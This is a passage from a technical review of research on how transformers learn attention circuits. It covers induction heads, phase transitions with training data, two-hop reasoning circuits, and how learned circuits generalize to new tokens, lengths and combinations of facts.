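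Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, ask instead which attention pattern is most probable given a certain amount of training data. Their Bayesian theory starts from a Gaussian prior over the weights and gives more probability to weights that fit the training data. The resulting posterior concentrates on a single attention pattern as the model's width and the sequence length T go to infinity.

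The model is one attention layer with one head and no causal mask. Its tokens are random, and its target at each position is the preceding token, with the first position copying the last. The head therefore has to learn what the first layer of an induction circuit does. By symmetry, a single number w describes its softmax attention:

attention to the previous token = w + (1 − w)/T

attention to every other token = (1 − w)/T

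The head averages all the tokens when w = 0 and copies the previous token when w = 1. In physics terms, w is an order parameter, and P, the number of training sequences, is the control parameter. As P passes a threshold, the most probable value of w jumps from nearly zero to a much larger value, a change called a first-order phase transition.

The jump comes from a competition between the prior and the data. To attend more to the previous token, the head must give it a higher score than the others, by an amount

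Δ = ln [ (1 + (T − 1)w) / (1 − w) ]

Larger scores need larger weights, which the prior penalizes in proportion to Δ². A small Δ incurs little penalty but also helps little, because the average includes T − 1 other tokens, and the previous token stands out from their random variation only once its share reaches about 1/√T. For T = 25, its share has to rise from 4% to about 20%, which requires Δ ≈ 1.8. For T = 10,000, it has to rise from 0.01% to about 1%, which requires Δ ≈ 4.6.

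For intermediate values of P, near-uniform attention and copying are therefore both local optima. Copying becomes the better one at a threshold of order

P* ~ T ln² T

The logarithm comes from the required score. The factor T depends on the theory's assumption that the variance of the target noise can grow in proportion to T.

Lavie and colleagues predict a more gradual change when attention is linear instead of softmax. When P is small, the head ignores the context. It begins to average the context at a second-order transition, where attention grows continuously from zero. As P increases further, the head shifts smoothly from averaging to copying. The threshold for copying is of order T^(3/2) m^(1/2) for an alphabet of m tokens, so softmax attention needs less data when sequences are long.

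In experiments with softmax attention, the jump occurred at about 300 training sequences, close to the predicted threshold. Networks trained with Adam gave nearly the same results as a sampling method designed to draw weights from the posterior. With linear attention, some training runs ended in a worse local minimum, and Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that reached the best one.

The posterior describes the final attention pattern for each value of P, not the path training takes to reach it. Each value of P is a separate experiment, so a jump in the pattern as P varies is different from a sudden drop in loss during one run. The transition also cannot explain the drop in Muşat and colleagues' equations, because they assume unlimited data, and with that much data Lavie and colleagues' theory favours copying from the beginning.

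They also suggest that a first-order transition makes copying impossible to anticipate from observable quantities in a model still below the threshold, which shows no sign of copying. But their theory does predict the threshold itself from the sequence length, the alphabet size and the settings of the prior.

### Induction circuits in these limits

None of these works predicts the formation of an induction head. Lavie and colleagues give the head the previous token as its target, whereas the first layer of an induction circuit learns only from gradients that pass through the second. They leave this two-layer case to future work. The convergence theorems concern the final loss and do not identify the circuit that achieves it.

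Bordelon and colleagues' equations come closest to describing how multi-layer attention circuits form, because they cover several layers whose attention patterns all learn together. With infinite d and a = 1, all attention scores start at zero. They also start at zero in Muşat and colleagues' model, where an induction circuit forms in a finite time. An induction circuit could also form in the infinite-dimensional limit if training lasts long enough, but Bordelon and colleagues did not apply their equations to an induction task, and solving them takes a lot of computation.

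In the infinite-depth limit with b = 1, each layer changes the residual stream by only about 1/L, so an induction circuit would have to spread both of its steps, copying the previous token and matching, over many layers. But in Muşat's 24-layer network, a single head was enough for each step.

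## Whether trained transformers contain the circuits in the proofs

A proof that gradient descent builds a circuit describes both the weights that training approaches and the path to them, meaning the order in which the circuit's parts form and the model's predictions along the way. A model can reach those weights by a different path, so the weights and the path need separate evidence.

The main convergence theorems for attention circuits all simplify training in some way.

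| Theorem | Weights trained | Starting weights | Training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | K₁, K₂ and O₂ | zero | staged, one step each | population |
| Nichani and colleagues | position scores in layer 1, token scores in layer 2 | zero in layer 1, small multiple of the identity in layer 2 | staged | population |
| Chen and colleagues | lag weights, feed-forward weights, one number in layer 2 | each head already prefers its own lag | staged | population |
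| Wang, E and colleagues | six numbers | small | staged by layer | population |
| Muşat and colleagues | α, β and γ | zero | joint | population |
| Wang, Nichani and colleagues | key-query and readout matrices | zero key-query matrices, weakly correct readouts | staged, or key-query matrices together on mixed data | finite sample |
| Ma and Sojoudi | four matrices in layer 2 | small and symmetric | joint | population |

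None of these theorems covers an ordinary transformer with all its weights trained from a random start. They also differ in the order in which the layers learn. In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the first layer finishes learning while the loss has barely moved, but in the equations of Muşat and colleagues, it develops last. With 100 pairs, the first layer in those equations gives the right item less than 4% of its attention when α and β have both reached 2, shortly before the loss falls. Both results are correct for their own tasks and starting weights, but they can't both describe the usual order in ordinary training.

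### Weights that match the constructions

For two-layer models, there is good evidence about which circuits are present at the end of training. In a disentangled transformer, researchers can compare each block of a weight matrix directly with the construction. For an ordinary attention-only transformer, Muşat and colleagues first had to change coordinates by multiplying the trained matrices by the token and position vectors, and by the value and output matrices of earlier heads. Each entry of the result is either the score between two tokens or positions, or the effect of one of them on the output. Together, the entries determine what the model does on every sequence.

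The same three blocks dominated in the causal-graph model of Nichani and colleagues and in this ordinary transformer trained on associative recall.

| Matrix | Number of blocks | Dominant block | Causal graph | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 key-query | 4 | position with position | the graph's adjacency matrix | each position with the one before it |
| Layer 2 key-query | 16 | query token with the token that layer 1 retrieved | identity matrix | diagonal |
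| Output | 8 | token that layer 2 retrieved | identity matrix | diagonal |

The agreement is more informative for the ordinary transformer, because it had to learn to write to separate directions, while a disentangled model keeps the blocks apart by design. The ordinary transformer's blocks also contained some noise from the random initialization and random batches. However, both models had only two layers with one head each, so few other solutions were possible.

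### Testing what the weights do

A large block of weights does not necessarily affect the model's answers. Ablation tests whether it does by removing part of a trained model and measuring how the answers change. Musat and colleagues (2026) removed all but a chosen set of coordinates from a 28-coordinate, two-layer model, then measured its accuracy on questions that require the context and on questions that require memorized partners.

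| Coordinates kept | Accuracy from context | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| the whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β and γ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| any two of α, β and γ | 0.05 or less | 0.06 or less |

The three induction coordinates are therefore enough for nearly all of the model's in-context accuracy, and the model needs all three. The last column shows that the model had memorized almost all the partners, but the rest of its weights usually overrode what it had memorized. Testing parts separately helps because, judging by its answers alone, the model would seem to have memorized few of the partners.

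Ablation tests a finished model, so it can't show how the circuit formed. Constrained retraining addresses this by repeating the training run with the weights restricted to a few chosen directions. In both the 2025 and 2026 papers, the learning curves were nearly the same as in the original run, so the circuit can form without help from the other weights. But the researchers chose the directions after seeing which ones had grown, and a similar curve does not prove that the unconstrained model took exactly the same path. On associative recall, the loss dropped slightly earlier in the constrained run, which suggests that the other 16 coordinates slowed the circuit's formation a little.

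### Two-hop reasoning in three layers

With a third layer, a transformer can combine two lookups in more than one way. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on five separate two-link chains. For example, the links A–B and B–C form a chain with B as the bridge and C as the end. Given the query A, the model must output C. The link A–B always comes before B–C, but links from other chains can come between them.

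The model had feed-forward layers, and all its weights were trained together. Skipping the feed-forward layers in the trained model hardly changed its accuracy, so the attention heads performed the computation.

Guo and colleagues compare the circuit the model learned with one they call the double induction head, which they adapted from the construction by Sanford and colleagues.

| Layer | Learned circuit: sequential query | Constructed circuit: double induction head |
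|---|---|---|
| 1 | B stores A, and C stores B | B stores A, and C stores B |
| 2 | the query A finds B and copies it | C finds the earlier B and copies the A stored there |
| 3 | the query uses B to find C | the query uses A to find C |

The learned circuit does both lookups at the query position. The constructed circuit first does a lookup at C to identify C's chain, so the query position needs only one more. For k hops, doing the lookups sequentially at the query position takes k + 1 layers, many more than the constructed circuit needs when k is large.

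For two hops, however, both circuits take three layers, so using the constructed one would not have saved any layers. The result does not show that transformers always follow one link per layer. Sanford and colleagues' trained six-layer models did well on up to 16 hops, which would take a sequential query 17 layers. Those models must have used a faster method, but their performance alone does not identify the circuit.

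### The guessing phase

Before learning the sequential query, the model also went through a stage that none of the theorems in the table describes. By about step 400, it had learned to choose among the five ends but could not tell which one belonged to the query, which gives an accuracy of about 20%. If the model divides its probability equally among the five, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. At around step 800, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

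To guess an end, the model has to rule out the bridges, which also appear second in a link. Guo and colleagues found that it did so by subtraction:

1. In layer 2, each token that comes second in a link attends equally to all earlier tokens that came first in a link, and collects them.
2. In layer 3, the query attends equally to all the tokens that come second in a link. Each of these raises its own score and lowers the scores of the tokens it has collected.
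3. A bridge such as B gains from its place in A–B but loses from its place in B–C. C never comes first in a link, so it keeps its high score.

At step 400, an end token raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of earlier bridges by 1.55. It had almost no effect on later bridges, so the model was using the context rather than a memorized set of tokens to suppress. These reductions add up over several tokens. According to the paper's main text, layer 1 already copied the preceding token at this stage, but the appendix describes attention spread over all earlier tokens. Layer 2 could work in either case, because the first token of a link is always at an odd position.

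The guessing phase therefore has its own multi-layer circuit. Training had to replace the attention patterns in layers 2 and 3 to reach the final solution. In associative recall, by contrast, the output weights learned on the plateau become part of the induction circuit.

Guo and colleagues also built a model with three trainable numbers, which can represent only the sequential query. Let S(u, M) = eᵘ/(eᵘ + M) be the attention on one item with score u when M others have score zero. With N tokens in the sequence and V in the vocabulary,

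w₁ = S(α, N),  w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N),  w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N)

L = −log S(30w₃, V)

Here w₁ is the strength of copying in layer 1, w₂ is the query's attention to the bridge, and w₃ is its attention to the end. The loss L stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped abruptly as all three numbers rose.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the guessing circuit causes the early progress and the sequential query causes the later jump. The simulation supports this, since it reproduces the jump but not the early progress. The simulation can't explain why training produces the sequential query rather than the double induction head, because it leaves out the double induction head.

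They also tested Llama2-7B, a pretrained language model. When they added one distracting chain to the prompt, the probability the model assigned to the right answer fell by about half, as if it were guessing between the ends of the two chains. After finetuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain, the model also answered well on prompts with up to five chains in total. This result is consistent with the sequential query, but a double induction head would ignore distracting chains equally well, and the team did not examine the finetuned model's heads.

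### Recovering circuits by projection

To identify a circuit without inspecting every head, Musat and colleagues project trained weights onto the basic operations in their theory. They trained attention-only models with five layers and one head per layer on two-hop lookups, with intermediate answers included in the targets. The projection has 1,428 coordinates, and a search repeatedly removes the one whose removal affects the model least.

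| Weights kept | Accuracy, model 1 | Accuracy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| all trained weights | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| all 1,428 coordinates | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| coordinates the search kept | 0.922 (7 coordinates) | 0.844 (5 coordinates) |
| four essential coordinates | 0.594 | 0.719 |

Projection did not lower accuracy in either model, so the weights outside the theoretical coordinates were not needed. This is strong evidence about these two models, but their architecture was designed to fit the theory, with merged key-query matrices and fixed value matrices. In an ordinary transformer, the projection could miss important weights.

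The stopping rule is also unclear. The search is supposed to stop before the loss reaches 100, but if the loss is an average per query, a model with every weight at zero would have a loss of only ln 48, or about 3.9.

The four essential coordinates in each model form a complete circuit, and neither circuit is a sequential query. The links in this experiment come in reverse order, for example B–C, then A–B, then the query A, so the B in A–B can attend back to B–C and retrieve C before the query uses it.

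In model 2, layer 1 copies the preceding token, and in layer 2, B finds and copies C. In layer 3, the query finds B and copies C from it. Model 1 starts the same way but does the single lookup at every position in layer 3. In layer 4, the query uses the position of the B it found to return there and copy C. This is the doubling step from Sanford and colleagues' construction.

The order of the links therefore helps determine which circuits are possible. In Guo and colleagues' data, the B in A–B comes before C and cannot attend to it, so neither of these two circuits would work. When the links are in reverse order, the double induction head fails because C comes before the A it would need to retrieve. A sequential query works in either order. The experiments also differ in architecture and training targets, so order alone may not explain why they led to different circuits.

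The remaining coordinates, which Musat and colleagues call aiding directions, are not part of the constructed circuits. In model 1, one of them makes the layer 4 query match the token B as well as its position. Model 2 has only one, which reduces attention to identical tokens in layer 2 and so probably leaves more attention for C. Removing the aiding directions lowers accuracy from 0.922 to 0.594 in model 1 and from 0.844 to 0.719 in model 2, although Musat and colleagues describe the gain from them as marginal in the main text. A construction can therefore describe the main route of information correctly and still leave out weights that the trained model relies on.

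### Three induction circuits in one model

An induction circuit needs a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. A model with three layers and one head per layer therefore has three pairs of heads that could form the circuit, even for a single lookup. Musat and colleagues trained such a model on in-context bigrams and varied two of its initial weights, β, which controls matching in layer 2, and β″, which controls matching in layer 3.

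| Previous-token head | Induction head | Coordinates | Tends to win when |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | layer 2 | α, β, γ | β and β″ both start large |
| layer 1 | layer 3 | α, β′, γ′ | β starts large |
| layer 2 | layer 3 | α′, β″, γ′ | β″ starts large |

In each of several thousand runs, β and β″ started at random values between 0 and 0.6, and every other coordinate started at zero. After training, Musat and colleagues kept one circuit at a time and counted the one that gave the lowest loss as the winner.

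The circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins when its own weights start largest, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a large β, which it does not use. The two-layer equations suggest that this is partly because a positive β gives α a gradient earlier, and both circuits that start in layer 1 need α. This does not explain why layer 3 then takes over the matching.

The boundary between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others is sharp, so a small change in the initial weights can change which circuit wins. The boundary between the two circuits that share α is gradual. Musat and colleagues suggest that these two cooperate, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both for the same heads. A large β″ might then help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3. Plots from 12 runs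 appear to fit this explanation, but the team did not test it by intervening on the circuits.

The experiment also restricted the weights to seven coordinates throughout training. It shows that the initial weights can determine which circuit forms in this simplified model. With ordinary random initialization, many more coordinates start away from zero, and the boundaries between initial weights that lead to different circuits could be different.

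### Induction heads in language-model pretraining

For language models, the best available test of the theory is the time at which induction heads appear. The formula Aoyama and colleagues fitted in 2025 gives the following predictions.

| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Updates before induction heads appear | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,024 | about 1,000 | 260 million |
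| 256 | 2,048 | about 650 | 340 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | about 780 | 410 million |

The formula leaves out model size, which agrees with the equations of Muşat and colleagues, where the dimension of the vectors does not affect the timing. But these equations cover only one head per layer. More heads sped up learning in Singh and colleagues' small networks, so it is less clear why larger language models, which usually have more heads, do not form induction heads earlier.

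Doubling the number of sequences per update reduces the number of updates by 23%. Theorems about the population loss cannot predict this effect of batch size because the population loss has no sampling noise. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's approximate formula for Adam would predict a 29% reduction, which is fairly close, although they did not derive it for induction circuits.

The quadratic law for context length has no such support. Doubling the sequence length in pretraining reduces the number of updates by 35%, but longer text also gives the model more to learn from, so this result does not test the law. A fair test would add irrelevant text while keeping the number of useful repetitions and predictions the same.

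## How learned circuits behave on data unlike the training data

A circuit that solves the training task keeps working on different data only if the change leaves its computation intact. For example, a head that only checks whether two tokens are equal gives the same scores after a consistent renaming of all the tokens. This invariance is a symmetry, and the symmetry a circuit needs depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

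| What is new | Harmless if |
|---|---|
| transition probabilities | the circuit uses the same weights for every transition table and estimates the probabilities by counting |
| tokens | rotating all the token vectors together leaves the attention scores unchanged |
| positions or lengths | shifting the tokens or adding irrelevant ones leaves the right position with the highest score |
| combinations of stored facts | each fact works equally well at every step of a chain |

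### New transition probabilities

In the causal-graph task, Nichani and colleagues prove that their trained two-layer model also works on transition tables unlike those in its training prior. The new table π̃ has to meet one condition: every entry must be at least δ/m, where m is the alphabet size and δ is the constant from their assumptions about training. With probability at least 0.99 over the draw of the sequence, the prediction f for a query token b then satisfies

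|f(a | b) − π̃(a | b)| ≤ C log T / T_eff^(cδ) for every answer a

The result holds because the weights store the graph and the rule for matching tokens, but no transition probabilities. The model estimates those by counting, whatever the transition table is. The condition on π̃ ensures that every token appears often enough for reliable counts. The bound in this result, like the one on the training loss, is weak at realistic sequence lengths.

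In the earlier two-state example, both tokens were equally common in every training sequence. Suppose the test table instead makes A follow A with probability 0.9 and B follow B with probability 0.6, so that 80% of tokens are A. With a matching strength of β = 5, the model gives A a probability of 0.41 after B, close to the correct 0.40. With β = 2, it gives 0.58, because positions that follow an A outnumber those that follow a B by four to one. Accurate prediction after a rare token therefore requires sharper matching than the balanced training data required.

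The guarantee does not cover a changed graph. Suppose the model has learned that each position's parent is the one before it, but in the test data the parent is two places back. The odd and even positions then form separate chains, which are independent given the table. The tokens right after earlier As therefore carry no information about A's row beyond the overall token frequencies, so the model predicts those frequencies. In the two-state example, its loss rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, no better than guessing. Ma and Sojoudi's search model avoids this problem because it reads each new graph's edges from its input.

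The theorem also assumes training on the population loss, which amounts to having unlimited tables. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 1 to 10,000 tables with 30 states each, then tested them on 10,000 other tables. The models had one head per layer and vectors of dimension 8 to 512.

| Training tables | Vector dimension | Result on new tables | Attention |
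|---|---|---|---|
| few | large | failure, because the model has memorized the training tables | uniform |
| many | 32 or less | failure, as on the training tables | mostly uniform |
| many | large | success | induction pattern |

The change from memorizing to estimating was sudden. Uniform attention is compatible with memorizing, because overall token frequencies may be enough to identify one of a few known tables.

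Even the successful models depended somewhat on the training prior. Lepage and colleagues drew each row from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how evenly a row spreads its probability. They trained with α = 0.1, and the error increased considerably on tables with larger α. One possible reason is that sequences of 1,000 tokens are still short for this task. Each state appears only about 33 times, and the best estimate of a transition seen n times is

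(n + α) / (33 + 30α)

A transition that has not occurred yet should get a probability of 0.003 when α = 0.1, but 0.016 when α = 1. A model that has learned the smoothing for α = 0.1 will therefore be too confident on more even transition tables. This does not contradict the theorem, because the prior matters less as the counts grow.

### New tokens

Lepage and colleagues also found a way to train a model on a single table without it memorizing the table. They randomly relabelled the 30 states in every sequence, which turns one table into as many as 30! (about 10³²) different ones. This worked about as well as training with a fresh table for every sequence.

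Relabelling reuses the same 30 learned vectors, so a 31st state would have no vector. Lepage and colleagues therefore tried drawing new random orthogonal vectors for every sequence. These models did only slightly worse than the best estimator, even with more than twice as many states as in training. The models with learned vectors got worse even when the number of states fell.

With random vectors, induction heads did not form at first, probably because the first layer's copy of the preceding token overwrote the information needed to identify the current one. Composition requires space to store this copy, and a model with fixed vectors can learn which directions are free. Lepage and colleagues solved the problem by adding empty dimensions to each random vector and using four layers with two heads each.

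Training on fresh vectors also helps because they cover every direction. In the associative-recall model of Muşat and colleagues, this makes the matching matrix a multiple of the identity, which works for any token vector. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a single attention layer without composed heads, attention becomes uniform if the test vectors are orthogonal to all the training vectors.

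### Induction or a fixed position

Learned circuits can fail at new positions when the training data allow a positional shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences with ℓ filler tokens, a trigger, an output token, another ℓ filler tokens and the trigger again. The model has to repeat the output token, which is always at position (T + 1)/2 in a sequence of T = 2ℓ + 3 tokens. The model can find this token either by matching the trigger, as an induction head does, or by calculating its position from the sequence length alone.

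With ℓ = 3, a training sequence has nine tokens and the answer is at position 5. A test sequence with one filler token before the first trigger and five after the output token also has nine tokens, but its answer is at position 3. Induction still works, while the shortcut returns the filler token at position 5.

The theorem's model has only one trained attention layer. Each input vector already contains the preceding token, which replaces the previous-token head, so the theorem does not describe how two layers learn to work together. Training starts from zero and consists of one gradient step on the value matrix and one on the merged key-query matrix.

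The second step strengthens both mechanisms. Let q_ℓ be the probability of length ℓ in training. Untrained attention gives each position a weight of 1/T, so the link from position T to position (T + 1)/2 gets a strength roughly proportional to q_ℓ/ℓ. Each length has its own positional link. The link that matches a trigger is the same for every length, so its strength adds up over lengths, but the N possible triggers have to share it. Kawata and colleagues therefore compare the strongest positional link with the sum over all lengths, which they call the max-sum ratio:

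R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

If ℓ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the triggers are 3, 4 or 5 places apart and

R = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.55

If ℓ is 4, 5 or 6, they are 6, 7 or 8 places apart and

R = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 0.41

The longer distances give a lower ratio, even though both sets contain three lengths.

The theorem has two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N. The model answers correctly for every pair of filler lengths that fits in the maximum context if R is below the lower threshold, and fails on some of these pairs if R is above the upper one. Because the theorem does not give the constants, we cannot use it to determine whether 0.41 is low enough for a particular number of triggers. In a simulation with two triggers, the shortcut dominated when ℓ was always 3 (R = 1), and induction dominated when ℓ ranged from 3 to 8 (R = 0.27).

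A version of the result for finite training sets has the same thresholds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires about 38 million sequences for the simulation with ℓ from 3 to 8 and a vocabulary of 16, which used only 8,192.

Lowering R has a computational cost, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the context length. Suppose there are four triggers and R has to be at most 1/4. Three distributions meet this target:

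| Distribution of ℓ | Average of ℓ² |
|---|---|
| equal probabilities from 1 to 31 | 336 |
| equal probabilities from 4 to 10 | 53 |
| probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 10 |

Kawata and colleagues prove that the last distribution requires the least computation per sequence. In general, the best distribution makes the probability of length ℓ proportional to ℓ for lengths 1 to N, so that every positional link is equally strong. If all lengths from ℓ = 1 upward were equally likely, the range of lengths would have to grow exponentially with N. The calculation ignores how many sequences training needs.

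Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, updating all its weights together with the AdamW optimizer. More varied lengths again improved accuracy on unequal distances and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, but the transition was less sharp. When a model has to learn its own previous-token head, the shortcut may have an additional advantage because it needs only one layer.

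### Longer sequences

Induction also relies on position, because its previous-token head has to attend to the position just before the current one. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) distinguishes heads by what happens when the input tokens change places. A positional head's attention stays on the same positions (invariance), while a symbolic head's attention moves with the tokens (equivariance). By this definition, a previous-token head is positional, and an induction head is symbolic with respect to the vectors it receives, which already contain each token's predecessor.

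Urrutia and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on two tasks with one to four hops. In the number task, each number is how many places to step back, and the chain ends at a letter. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair, so the model can follow the chain without using distances. The number task required both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task required only symbolic ones.

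On the number task, the models learned one-hop chains first, then chains of two, three and four hops, as more positional heads formed. On the letter task, they learned all four chain lengths at nearly the same time, when a symbolic head formed in the last layer.

Long sequences are a problem for both kinds of head because attention spreads over more tokens. In the earlier induction example, a match with a score of 5 gets 97% of the attention when four other positions have a score of zero, but only 13% when 1,000 do. Urrutia and colleagues look for a further difference between the tasks by measuring the discrepancy, the largest possible gap between the highest and second-highest scores at a given length.

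Their models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For heads built by hand with a single rotation angle θ per position, the discrepancy at length n is at most

number task: min{1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²}

letter task: 1 − cos(ω − nθ), where ω is 2π divided by the number of letters

In the number task, all the keys start in the same direction, and only the rotation separates them. With n keys on a circle, at least two are within 2π/n of each other, so their scores are nearly equal. In the letter task, each letter has its own direction, and a small θ blurs these directions only slightly. The bounds below are for eight letters and use the dominant second-layer angles of the two trained models (0.8 for numbers and 0.0027 for letters).

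| Length | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.077 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Urrutia and colleagues tested the trained models by adding irrelevant tokens without changing the hops. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% for sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, but the models mostly failed the number task beyond the training length. The theory predicts this ordering but not the exact lengths. At these settings, its bound for letters falls to zero at about 291 tokens, far below the 850 the trained model handled. Unlike those in the construction, the trained model's heads can combine several rotation angles.

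GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar difference on one-hop versions of the tasks when they answered without written reasoning. At length 100, their accuracy was below 10% with numbers and above 65% with letters. This is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the team could not examine these models' attention heads, and language models may struggle to count positions for other reasons.

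### New combinations of stored facts

A model that can recall two facts separately from its weights may not be able to combine them. For example, it may correctly answer that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth works at a bank, but be unable to answer where Anna's mother works without writing out the intermediate step.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on artificial facts. All the facts appeared on their own, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. The models first memorized the training questions, then learned to answer new questions that combined facts from different two-hop training questions. If a fact had only appeared on its own, the models later learned to use it as the first hop but never as the second.

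Training on a fact as the first hop did not teach models to use it as the second. Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question but kept them in the first. The models then failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, while their other answers were unaffected. The model above would therefore need to see "Beth works at a bank" as the second hop of some other question, such as one about Carl's sister Beth.

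The causal mask helps explain why the first hop is easier. After reading "Anna's mother", the model has the same internal vector whether the question ends there or continues, so training on the single fact also trains the first hop. Ye and colleagues found that, as training continued, vectors for the same intermediate person became similar whichever fact they came from. A second hop that already works for that person can then use any of these vectors. This step occurred when 80% of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions, but not when 50% or 30% did.

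*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry and located the problem in the upper layers. When the model is asked only where Beth works, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are still finding Beth, so the upper layers have to retrieve her employer, which training on the single fact has not taught them to do.

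Two experiments support this explanation. A linear map from layer 5 to the final layer was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers do more computation for those questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. This substantially improved accuracy on new second hops, even though the training included no two-hop questions about those facts.

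Another experiment used looped models, in which the upper four layers reuse the weights of the lower four. A fact stored for the first hop is therefore also available for the second. The table gives the looped models' accuracy on two-hop questions that use facts that appeared only on their own in training.

| Architecture and data | New first hop | New second hop | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, artificial facts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
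| Llama-style, artificial facts | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, facts from Wikidata | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, facts from Wikidata | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Without the loop, accuracy on artificial facts stayed near chance whenever the second hop was new. Sharing weights mostly solves this problem, but accuracy is still lower when both hops are new, so the two hops are not fully interchangeable. The problem is specific to facts stored in the weights. When the facts are in the context, every layer can retrieve them by attention, and the weights only need to store the matching rule.
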